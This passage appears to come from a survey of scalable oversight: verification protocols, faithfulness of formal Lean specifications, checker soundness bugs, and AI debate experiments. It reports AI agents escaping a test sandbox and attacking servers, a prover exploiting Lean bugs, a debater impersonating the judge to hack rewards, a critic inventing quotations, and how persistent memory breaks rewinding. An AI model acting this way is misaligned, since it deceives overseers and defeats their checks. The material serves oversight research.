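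Simple redundancy, such as taking a majority vote on each judgement, doesn't help much with a long chain of judgements. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 judgements all being right, and 101 people vote on each, giving 101,000 answers. A liar can reverse one judgement by falsifying 51 answers, only 0.05% of the total. The verifier would then need about 9,100 random checks to be 99% confident of finding a false answer, even though there are only 1,000 judgements. Adding more people doesn't change this, because the number of lies needed grows in proportion to the number of answers. Majority votes protect against honest mistakes scattered at random, but not against a liar who concentrates the false answers on one judgement.

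Follow-up questions can also make a computation fragile. Suppose the first answer in a medical review decides which of two sets of 1,000 questions the program asks next. A prover can lie about the first answer and then answer the next 1,000 questions truthfully. Under the definition, this is only one wrong answer, even though it led the program to ask the wrong set of questions.

The theorem also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but human raters don't. If a second rater disagrees with the first 5% of the time, an honest prover will fail about 23 of 459 checks. The verifier then has to distinguish a mismatch rate of 5% from one of about 6%, which takes more than 10,000 checks for 99% reliability.

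Finally, the verifier needs evidence that the computation is robust. For a simple vote, the prover's list of answers provides it. If 66% of the listed answers are "yes" and the checks rule out an error rate above 1%, the true share of "yes" answers is at least 65%. For a more complicated program, somebody has to work out how many wrong answers it tolerates, and the theorem takes that number as given.

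### Restoring the prover's earlier state

If the prover is an AI model on a machine that the verifier controls, the verifier doesn't need the hash. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai, Rothblum and Xi, October 2026) describes how the verifier can instead save a copy of the model's state once the model has settled on its list, and restore that copy before each question. The model's reply about record 17 then can't depend on whether the verifier has already asked about record 16, so its replies are the same as if it had written down the whole list in advance. Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination similarly let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent.

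In the full protocol, the model also encodes a record of the program's run, so that a mistake in an ordinary step would show up in many places. The verifier reads a few symbols of the encoding and restores the model before reading each one.

Rewinding requires no unproven cryptographic assumption, and the guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Avoiding such assumptions became more important in the autumn of 2026. The paper cites an October preprint that derives a subexponential-time attack on elliptic curves, assuming that the recent AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis are correct. Dropping the hash also saves work. In a test on an ordinary computation without an oracle, the rewindable prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than the prover of Flock, a leading system for succinct arguments.

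The guarantee depends on the model having no memory outside the saved state. If the model can write a note to a file or website and read it after the restore, it can coordinate its answers, and the protocol is no longer sound. The saved copy must also include the model's source of random numbers. A developer who runs the model in a sealed environment can meet both conditions, but a user who reaches the model over the internet can't.

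### An experiment with handwritten digits

The four researchers tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The oracle is a small classifier that predicts the digit from six pixels of an image. It is right for 59.4% of random selections of pixels. The program runs the classifier on many such selections from one image and outputs whether more than half of the predictions are a given digit.

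| Questions the program asks | Questions the verifier asks (median) | Verifier's time compared with running the program |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times as long |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times as long |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39 times as long |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The second column barely changes because the robustness barely changes. At every size, reversing the result for a typical image would take about 31% wrong answers, and 77 random checks would all miss them less than once in two trillion tries. Verifying becomes faster than running the program at about seven million questions. The prover takes about 60 times as long as running the program.

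The time comparison understates how much the verifier would save in realistic cases, because both sides looked up the classifier's answers in a precomputed table. If each answer required a large model or a person, asking 80 questions instead of 67 million would matter far more than a few milliseconds.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* acknowledges that the task was easy. The verifier could have estimated this majority without a prover by asking about roughly 80 random selections. A prover becomes useful when the program does more with the answers than count them, or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and the experiment tested neither. The researchers also picked 50 images whose results were already robust, so the experiment can't show how common robustness is.

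### Showing that no better rule exists

Besides counting, a verifier can use a small sample to estimate a model's accuracy on its own. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a buyer trying out a seller's model whose accuracy is 80%. By a standard bound, 738 random cases are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however large the model is.

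The buyer still doesn't know whether 80% is good, because another model of the same type might reach 95%. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) asks whether a prover can show that its model is nearly the best in a given class, and whether checking this takes less data than finding the model. Scientists make similar claims. If accordion players get more cancer, a careful study has to show that their age doesn't explain it better.

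The simplest example concerns rules with one cutoff, such as "ill if the blood value is above $c$". Suppose 10% of people are ill with a value below 40, and another 10% are healthy with a value above 60. A cutoff above 60 misses the first group, a cutoff below 40 wrongly flags the second, and a cutoff in between gets both groups wrong. So every cutoff is wrong for at least 10% of people. The prover may need a lot of data to find these two groups, but the verifier can confirm their sizes with a small sample.

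Learning a good rule with $d$ separate cutoffs for $d$ ranges of values takes a number of examples proportional to $d$. The verifier needs only about $\sqrt{d}$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But the accepted rule may have up to twice the error rate of the best rule, plus a small margin.

Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class of rules for which verifying takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. Every rule in the class is wrong about exactly half of the possible cases, so the best rule is the one whose wrong half comes up least often. To confirm that a rule is the best, the verifier has to learn which cases are rare, which is most of the work of finding the rule. Later work, such as *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), has added more classes where a prover helps, but no theorem shows that a prover helps for every class.

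Another of their protocols reduces the number of labels the verifier needs, rather than the number of examples. It works if each example has a single correct label. The verifier obtains 424 labelled examples, mixes them with a large number of unlabelled ones, and asks the prover to label them all. It rejects if the prover gets any of the 424 wrong. A prover who mislabels more than 1.25% of the whole collection passes with a probability below 0.5%. If the prover passes, the verifier can train its own rule on the labels.

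These are questions with planted answers, like the ones Bob tried to set for Alice in the factoring debate. Bob had trouble making his questions look real, but here the planted examples come from the same source as the rest, so the prover cannot tell them apart.

### Checking a description of a whole population

A small sample also gives a poor estimate of how many different values occur in a population, because it usually misses the rare ones. If there are $N$ possible values, estimating how many occur takes on the order of $N/\log N$ observations. Herman and Rothblum (2022) proved in *Verifying The Unseen* that a verifier helped by an untrusted prover needs only about $\sqrt{N}$. For a million possible values, the formulas give roughly 72,000 and 1,000, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The same reduction applies to measuring how evenly the values are spread.

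A prover can help by describing the entire distribution, so that the verifier only has to test whether its own observations fit the description. Suppose the prover says that a million values are all equally common, when in fact half of them never occur. Among 10,000 observations there are about 50 million pairs, so if the prover were right, about 50 pairs would match. The verifier will find about 100. With $N$ possible values, matching pairs become common once the number of observations passes $\sqrt{N}$, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday.

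Once the verifier trusts the description, any question about the distribution is an ordinary computation, which the prover can back with a succinct argument. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) uses this to cover nearly every property a computer can work out from a full description, assuming nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The verifier needs about $\sqrt{N}/\rho^2$ observations, where $\rho$ is the error it will tolerate (not the stability parameter), and no protocol can do much better. The honest prover needs about $N$ observations.

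The tolerance matters in practice. With $\rho$ at 10% and a million possible values, the formula gives 100,000 observations, which is not much less than a full study would need. With a trillion values it gives 100 million, one ten-thousandth of the number of possible values. The method is therefore most useful for very large and varied populations, if the verifier can observe them itself. Herman and Rothblum point out that verification is impossible with no access to the distribution.

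### When the source itself is wrong

Checking the prover's answers against a source gives good evidence about the world only if the source is accurate. Suppose a hospital asks whether its patients weigh more than 75 kilograms on average. The average in its records is 77, but all the hospital's scales read 3 kilograms too high, so the true average is 74. An honest prover copies the records, and the verifier checks 459 of the copies against the database and finds no discrepancy. Weighing the patients again on the same scales would give the same wrong answer.

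Robustness doesn't help here, because the faulty scales have changed all of the records. The conclusion is robust to errors in 1% of the records, since those errors move the average by at most 1 kilogram if no weight can be off by more than 100 kilograms.

Unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument, a shared fault is present in every measurement, so reweighing a handful of patients on a scale from another manufacturer would probably reveal it. The verifier needs a second instrument whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

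A biased selection of studies is harder to notice. Suppose researchers run 200 trials of a drug that does nothing, and 10 favour the drug by chance. Journals publish those 10 and only 5 of the others. A prover who reports that two thirds of the published trials favour the drug is telling the truth, and a verifier can read all 15 papers without finding a mistake. The evidence against the drug is in the 185 unpublished trials, which the verifier can't sample. If the researchers had registered every trial before starting it, the verifier could sample from the register and would soon find that most of the results are missing.

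Goldwasser and colleagues raise the same problem for a company that trains models for clients. A cryptographic proof can show that the company ran the promised training program, but not whether the data were skewed. Their own protocols do better because the verifier draws its own examples and judges the model on those. However, these examples must still come from the population the client cares about. The researchers also say their method doesn't address most of the reasons that many published findings fail to replicate, such as the incentives of researchers and journals.

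### Claims that hinge on a few records

Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are robust. A single data set can support both robust and non-robust claims. Suppose a trial has 5,000 patients on a drug and 5,000 on a placebo, and the verifier can compare any patient's record with what actually happened.

| Claim | Wrong records needed to make it false | Random checks for 99% confidence |
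|---|---|---|
| More patients recovered on the drug (1,500 against 1,000) | 500 | 90 |
| More patients died on the drug (60 against 40) | 20 | 2,055 |
| No patient had a stroke | 1 | 9,900 |

The wording of a claim can matter as much as the data. If the drug had no effect, a simple statistical test gives about a 4.4% chance of a difference at least as large as 60 deaths against 40, which is significant at the customary 5% limit. With 59 deaths instead of 60, the chance is about 5.5%, which is not significant. One wrong record is therefore enough to make "significantly more patients died" false, whereas it takes 20 to make "more patients died" false. A verifier should prefer claims about the size of an effect to claims that the effect passes a threshold.

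A claim that depends on a single record is hard to verify only when that record could be any of thousands, as with the claim that nobody had a stroke. If the claim is instead that at least one patient had a stroke, the prover can name the patient, and the verifier checks one record.

Claims that something never happens, including many safety claims, usually have this form. Finding no stroke in 459 random records supports only the weaker claim that fewer than about 1% of the patients had one. It is easier to check that an effect is absent than that an event never happened. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a study which concludes that no genetic variant on a certain chromosome is associated with a disease. This means that no rule based on one of these variants predicts the disease noticeably better than always giving the same answer. Because that is a claim about averages over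 a population, one patient's wrong record can't overturn it.

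## Whether the formal statement says what is in dispute

Verifying that "more patients died" can be very different from verifying that "significantly more patients died." Wording matters at least as much when the evidence is a formal proof. A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes its formal specification, which somebody wrote to represent a question people asked in words. So a dishonest debater who can't prove a false claim may still be able to prove a true one that looks like it.

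### A safety claim that every pump satisfies

Take the infusion pump whose controller must never order more than 500 milligrams a day. Alice expresses this as "the remaining allowance never falls below zero" and proves it in Lean:

```
theorem pump_safe (dose : Nat → Nat) (day : Nat) :
    0 ≤ 500 - dose day := Nat.zero_le _
```

Here `dose day` is the number of milligrams ordered on a given day, and `Nat` is the type of natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtraction in `Nat` stops at zero because there are no negative numbers, so 2 − 3 = 0. If the controller orders 800 milligrams, the remaining allowance is 500 − 800 = 0, and the claim holds. The proof, the part after `:=`, cites only the fact that no natural number is below zero, so it works for every pump, including one that delivers a lethal dose every day.

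The same formula would be correct with integers instead of natural numbers, because 500 − 800 would be −300. The formula `dose day ≤ 500` would also be correct. So is `dose day - 500 = 0` in the natural numbers, since the result is zero exactly when the dose is at most 500. A reviewer therefore can't simply ban subtraction.

Division has a similar trap, because Lean sets $x/0 = 0$. Suppose a device passes if its failures divided by its trials is at most 1/100. An untested device has 0 failures in 0 trials, and 0/0 = 0, so it passes. Division of natural numbers also rounds down. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrote $12^{1/7}$, which is about 1.43. Lean computed 1/7 as 0 and evaluated the expression to 1.

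These conventions are deliberate. A Lean function must return a value for every input of its type, and returning 0 lets many rules hold without exceptions. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Buzzard gives $(a+b)/c = a/c + b/c$ as the standard example. No contradiction follows, because rules such as $(a/c) \times c = a$ still require $c$ to be nonzero. One alternative is a third truth value for undefined expressions, but in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, Paulson (2021) objects that it would force mathematicians to give up classical logic.

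### Hypotheses, quantifiers and axioms

A theorem of the form "if $H$, then $C$" is true whenever $H$ can't hold. Alice could prove any dosing rule for patients who weigh both less than 40 kilograms and more than 60. In a long specification, the two halves of such a contradiction may be hundreds of lines apart.

Leaving out a hypothesis can instead make a true claim unprovable. According to one textbook theorem, a nonempty set of invertible matrices that contains all products and inverses of its members also contains the identity matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) examines an AI translation of this theorem that left out the word "invertible". Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the remaining conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

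*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows both kinds of error in one theorem, which holds that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum. The theorem becomes false if the translator omits "nonempty". It becomes trivial if the translator swaps "there is an $x$" and "for every $y$", because for each $y$ we can choose $x = y$, where the function is at least as large as it is at $y$. In a debate, the false version would deprive an honest Alice of a win she deserves, and the trivial one would let a dishonest Alice win.

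A cruder problem arises when a file declares the disputed claim as an axiom, because anyone can then prove the claim by citing it. A program can catch this by listing the axioms the theorem depends on, since ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones.

Detecting that a formal statement has the wrong meaning is much harder to automate. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports an attempt to do so with a series of guards. In the first run, all five formalizations were empty files, which compile without errors. After a guard ruled those out, a file defined "congruent number" as `True`. Five such failures occurred in succession, each getting past the guards against the earlier ones.

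### How often translations go wrong

Zhang and colleagues gave AI systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean's library and error messages, produced well-formed statements for 87.2% of the 227, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as having the right meaning. Three people then reviewed the 67 well-formed statements that the judges had rejected, and for 54 of them a majority confirmed that the translation was wrong.

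Error messages helped the agent write well-formed Lean statements more than they helped it preserve the meaning. Across the agent's configurations, access to error messages raised the share of well-formed statements by an average of 49.3 percentage points, but statements whose meaning the judges rejected accounted for 22.1 of those points.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, wrote well-formed statements for 94.3% and 96.0% of the set. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of these translations, but two AI models reviewed those 54 more closely and found only 4 wrong. The true number of errors may be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and one of the two reviewers was Opus 5.5 itself.

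An average error rate also doesn't show whether a translator is less faithful to incorrect steps than to correct ones, which in a debate would help whichever side was wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the software corrected it because the step wouldn't compile otherwise.

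All these figures measure accidental errors, but a debater who writes the specification can try many translations and submit the one that is easiest to prove.

### When a system solves the wrong problem

Collections of formal problems contain many misstatements, even though their authors had no reason to mislead anyone. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five such collections, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of these a program could certify the fault, for instance by finding numbers that make the claimed theorem false. The versions overlap, so these counts aren't error rates. In a sample of 20 problems with certified faults, two AI provers solved none as written. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other two.

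A proof can look like a breakthrough when the formal statement is weaker than the intended one. Late in 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the formal version of problem 124 from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof of it. The formal version of problem 480 had $m \ne 0$ instead of $n \ne 0$.

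Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten linked projects on fast multiplication of large integers. The platform hosting them listed five as proved, but only three of these established the full claim, and the other two covered only special cases. In another project, an AI agent produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none of them was progress toward proving the target.

A translated proof may also differ from the argument it is supposed to confirm. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem Lean checked still stands, but a judge who wants to know whether the written argument works would need other evidence. They also prove that faithful translation is, in a precise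 sense, harder than the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no program can solve in general.

### Bugs in the checkers

A bug in the checker can also let a false claim win. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

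This was one of several such bugs that summer. The Lean Language Reference's release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe five of them. The table mentions nanoda and lean4lean, two independent proof checkers, and comparator, which checks whether a file proves a trusted reference statement using only permitted axioms.

| Bug | Found by | What would stop a false proof |
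|---|---|---|
| Kernel bug fixed on 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | comparator |
| Bug behind the Collatz "disproof", fixed on 28 July | Ramana Kumar | nanoda, unless the proof also exploited a separate bug there |
| Faulty reuse of earlier comparisons, fixed in September | OpenAI's models | nanoda |
| A check that the kernel could skip, fixed in September | OpenAI's models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
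| Overflowing memory counter, fixed in September | OpenAI's models | Any checker that doesn't run on Lean's own runtime |

The Collatz bug got past comparator, as did another bug listed in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). Exploiting these bugs takes a deliberately constructed input. An honest mathematician is unlikely to produce one by accident, but a debater trained to win might learn to construct one.

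Researchers disagree somewhat about how likely AI agents are to exploit a bug in Lean. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had seen no agent try to do so unless asked to. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on a bug in one of Lean's search commands, which could report success without an ordinary kernel check. They expect models trained by reward to find any such loophole if it raises their score.

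The main defence is to run several checkers written by different people, because a proof that exploits a bug in one will usually fail in another. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public comparison. He also wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis tested these defences on a large scale. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, 17 million lines of Lean that he had made with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after establishing that the formal statement was right, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the kernel accepted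 all 175,187 modules and that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms. nanoda checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

More checkers can't correct a bad specification, because they all read the same one. All 36 would accept Alice's theorem about the pump.

### Whether a flaw can hide in the specification

A one-line theorem has few places where a flaw could go unnoticed, but software needs a much longer specification. The original specification for the seL4 microkernel was about 4,900 lines long, with roughly 200,000 lines of proof. A reviewer of such a specification is in much the same position as the judge of an obfuscated argument, because one wrong line in a long text could invalidate the conclusion. A proof checker can't do this review, because no formal rule determines whether a definition matches what people meant.

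Suppose Bob knows that a pump is dangerous, and Alice has a valid proof that it meets a 5,000-line specification. Bob can infer that the specification is wrong somewhere, but he may be unable to find the faulty line.

Unlike the honest debater in the physics experiments, though, he may not have to find the faulty line. If he can describe a day on which a pump delivers 800 milligrams, and the specification allows it, he has shown that the specification is inadequate. The judge can run that test mechanically, and Alice's theorem about the remaining allowance fails it immediately.

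Bob needs a concrete failure for this. If he distrusts the pump only because he has seen many similar pumps fail, he has no specific case to run, and the obfuscated arguments problem returns in full. The judge can't side with him on suspicion alone, just as with any long argument.

It therefore matters who writes the specification. If Alice writes it, she can look for weaknesses that Bob would struggle to demonstrate. If the overseers write it before the debate, any flaws are accidental, but a system searching for a proof will tend to find them, because a statement that is too weak is easier to prove. The flaw in Problem 124 was easy to diagnose because the proof was trivial. In a proof of several million lines, a reviewer could easily miss the one place where it relies on 500 − 800 being 0.

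Repeated failure to prove a formal statement can be a sign that the statement is false. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalized part of statistical learning theory, the AI agent reviewed three false target statements several times without catching the errors. It kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. The project now recommends that people review every target before anyone tries to prove it, and recheck the statement when a proof keeps failing.

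### The dispute over world models

A specification for a physical system also needs a model of the world, and a proof about the model does not cover anything the model leaves out. The pump's proof, for example, may assume that the motor delivers exactly what the controller commands. The proposal for guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues includes a world model as one of its three components.

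Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such models of most of the world are out of reach, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, in more detail than anyone could supply. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes the same objection about biology and thinks an adequate model would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

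Defenders of formal methods accept that few engineers use them today, but expect this to change as AI systems become better at mathematics and attackers become more dangerous. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it forbids selling drugs without them. He also describes how his group extracted a program for addition from a trained network and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, not just those the network was trained on. This shows that a proof can cover what a network has learned, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection, because addition needs no model of the world.

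A model can be useful without being complete. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, state that the model must allow everything the real system can do. It may also allow behaviour that never occurs. If engineers assume that the motor delivers up to 10% more than the controller orders, they can limit orders to 450 milligrams and prove that the patient never receives more than 495, without predicting the motor's exact behaviour. If the motor can in fact exceed an order by 15%, the proof is still valid, but the patient may receive 517.5 milligrams.

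Kang and Kim illustrate the danger with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents in an isolated environment, and the agents escaped through a package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers. The people who tested the environment had treated the registry as a way to download packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Nobody had formally proved that the environment was secure, but a proof based on the same assumption about the registry would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped. People had designed every part of that system, so models can fail to match reality outside biology too.

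Long proofs have become much easier to write, but that doesn't answer Dickson's objection, because we can't learn what a motor or a registry can really do by proving more. Kang and Kim nevertheless hold that only a proof can establish that a system is safe in every case, and recommend designing systems that contain AI agents so that such a proof exists before deployment. They also expect failures to come from the proof's assumptions.

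### Reviewing a specification once

Supporters of proof can reply that reviewing a specification is far less work than reviewing an argument. The Riemann release has 17 million lines of proof, but its main statements take only twenty-odd lines. A reviewer has to read those lines and the definitions they depend on, and can ignore the rest. A lemma such as $\log(x/x) = 0$, which Lean accepts even for $x = 0$, may look absurd, but it can't make a correctly stated theorem false.

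Reviewers can also test a short specification clause by clause. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does this for the Riemann release, which also covers a family of related functions. In two of the statements about those functions, changing a "less than" to "less than or equal to" would make the claim false, because some of the functions have other zeros on the boundary.

AI systems can help with the reading, but they make different kinds of errors. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed as faithful were weakened versions. GPT-6 Sol passed no weakened statements, but it recognized only 52.4% of the faithful ones. A cautious overseer would prefer GPT-6 Sol's errors, which leave more work for people but don't let a false claim through.

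If many proofs use the same definitions, reviewing those definitions once also helps in checking all of them. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before Alpöge's proof, so experts had examined it before anyone had a result to defend. In May 2025, a contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive proposed a general version of this arrangement, in which one party writes the reference theorem and an untrusted agent supplies the proof.

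Experts need to vet a mathematical definition only once, but the match between a model and a physical system has to be checked at each installation. A hospital that buys the same pump with a different motor can reuse the proof and the 500-milligram limit, but it has to measure again whether the motor stays within 10% of what the controller commands.

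## Whether AI debaters produce flaws that nobody can find

An overseer could avoid much of the work of writing and reviewing specifications if a person or a trained model could judge debates well enough. Whether they can depends in part on how often AI debaters produce obfuscated arguments. If such arguments are rare, the honest side can usually point to the flaw, and a judge may manage without a proof checker. The number of disputes a machine can check matters much more if obfuscated arguments are common.

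Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in debates between people. Researchers have since run many debates between AI systems, but mostly on questions where the honest side could expose an error by looking something up, redoing a short calculation or trying an example.

### Arguments about a story that both debaters can read

One early success also used human debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Judges picked the right one of two answers 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single consultant, who argued for an answer assigned at random. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy.

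Michael and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem, but their task gave debaters little opportunity to make them. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, both debaters had the full text, and the software marked verbatim quotations as genuine. A false claim about the plot usually conflicts with some passage, which the honest debater can find by reading. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story, a mistake that a better debater would have avoided. The researchers also acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may not have found the strongest strategies.

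Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, said in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that after months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. He added that the approach doesn't work if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

Language models soon replaced humans as debaters on the same set of stories. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a similar result from training a model to debate itself. These debates had the same limitation as the human ones, since the evidence was a text that the debaters could search. Most also dropped the tree of subclaims in which flaws were hidden in the 2020 arguments.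 Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes a design in which the judge evaluates one continuous transcript, which makes the process less brittle but may make some questions impossible to resolve.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) moved beyond texts hidden from the judge, using nine tasks that included mathematics, coding, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Each question had two candidate answers, and many questions were short enough that an honest debater could redo the whole problem, so an argument that neither side could search for flaws was very unlikely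 to come up.

### Stronger models, but still short arguments

An honest critic can refute a wrong computer program more easily than a wrong proof, because the critic needs only one input on which the program fails and doesn't have to find the faulty line. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. A strong model proposed an answer, a copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged.

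Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement. This is consistent with errors that a single example can expose. A critic who was sure that a program was wrong but couldn't produce a failing input would have been in the position Barnes described. The study's main scores record whether the critic disagreed and whether the judge was right, so they don't distinguish such cases.

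Short factual disputes leave even less room for a hidden flaw. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known technologies, such as mirror life. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy also rose for one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%, but fell for another, Claude Sonnet 4, from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance.

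The human result shows that a judge can fail even when the flaw is easy to see, so it would be a mistake to put too much weight on whether obfuscated arguments are rare. These judges read at most 600 words, about facts that the debaters could state directly, and they still chose the wrong one of two answers 42% of the time. Their task was harder than average, because the researchers deliberately balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic.

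### A critic who knows the answer is wrong

The recent work closest to Barnes's situation is in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition problems. The model wrote solutions as Alice and criticized them as Bob, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether Alice's final answer was right.

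Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when she was trained on the true answers.

In a side experiment, the researchers froze Alice and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. He became reasonably good at saying whether her answer was right when they rewarded him for that, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. So Bob could learn to recognize wrong solutions much more easily than he could learn to show a judge that they were wrong.

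Obfuscation could explain this gap, but there are more ordinary explanations. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too noisy to learn from, or may rarely change its verdict, whatever the debaters argue. Bob can also recognize a wrong answer by solving the problem himself and comparing results, without looking for the flaw. The experiment scored verdicts, not whether Bob named the step where Alice went wrong, so it doesn't show whether he failed to find the flaw or found it and couldn't explain it.

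The opposite failure, in which Bob wins against a correct solution, was easier to see. Before the researchers limited the length of his critiques, he won on almost every problem by writing at length, whether or not Alice was right. With a weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused her of misreading the question. One version of his instructions told him that if he couldn't find a mistake, he should direct the judge to the part that deserved most attention instead of conceding. An honest critic facing an obfuscated argument would do the same. Training produced the same nitpicking critic even when Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. A judge that learned to trust suspicion without evidence would therefore reject many correct answers.

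Limiting critiques to 150 words kept the game balanced, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error. When Alice was asked to write in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with no critic and no numbering.

### An attempt to train the protocol built for the problem

Guan and Hou started from Barnes's problem in work presented at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They trained two small Llama models to play the prover-estimator game. The questions were again about long stories, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 served as the oracle for the last subclaim.

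The estimator and prover learned little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. In a sample transcript from a model with 3 billion parameters, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though its prompt contained the whole story.

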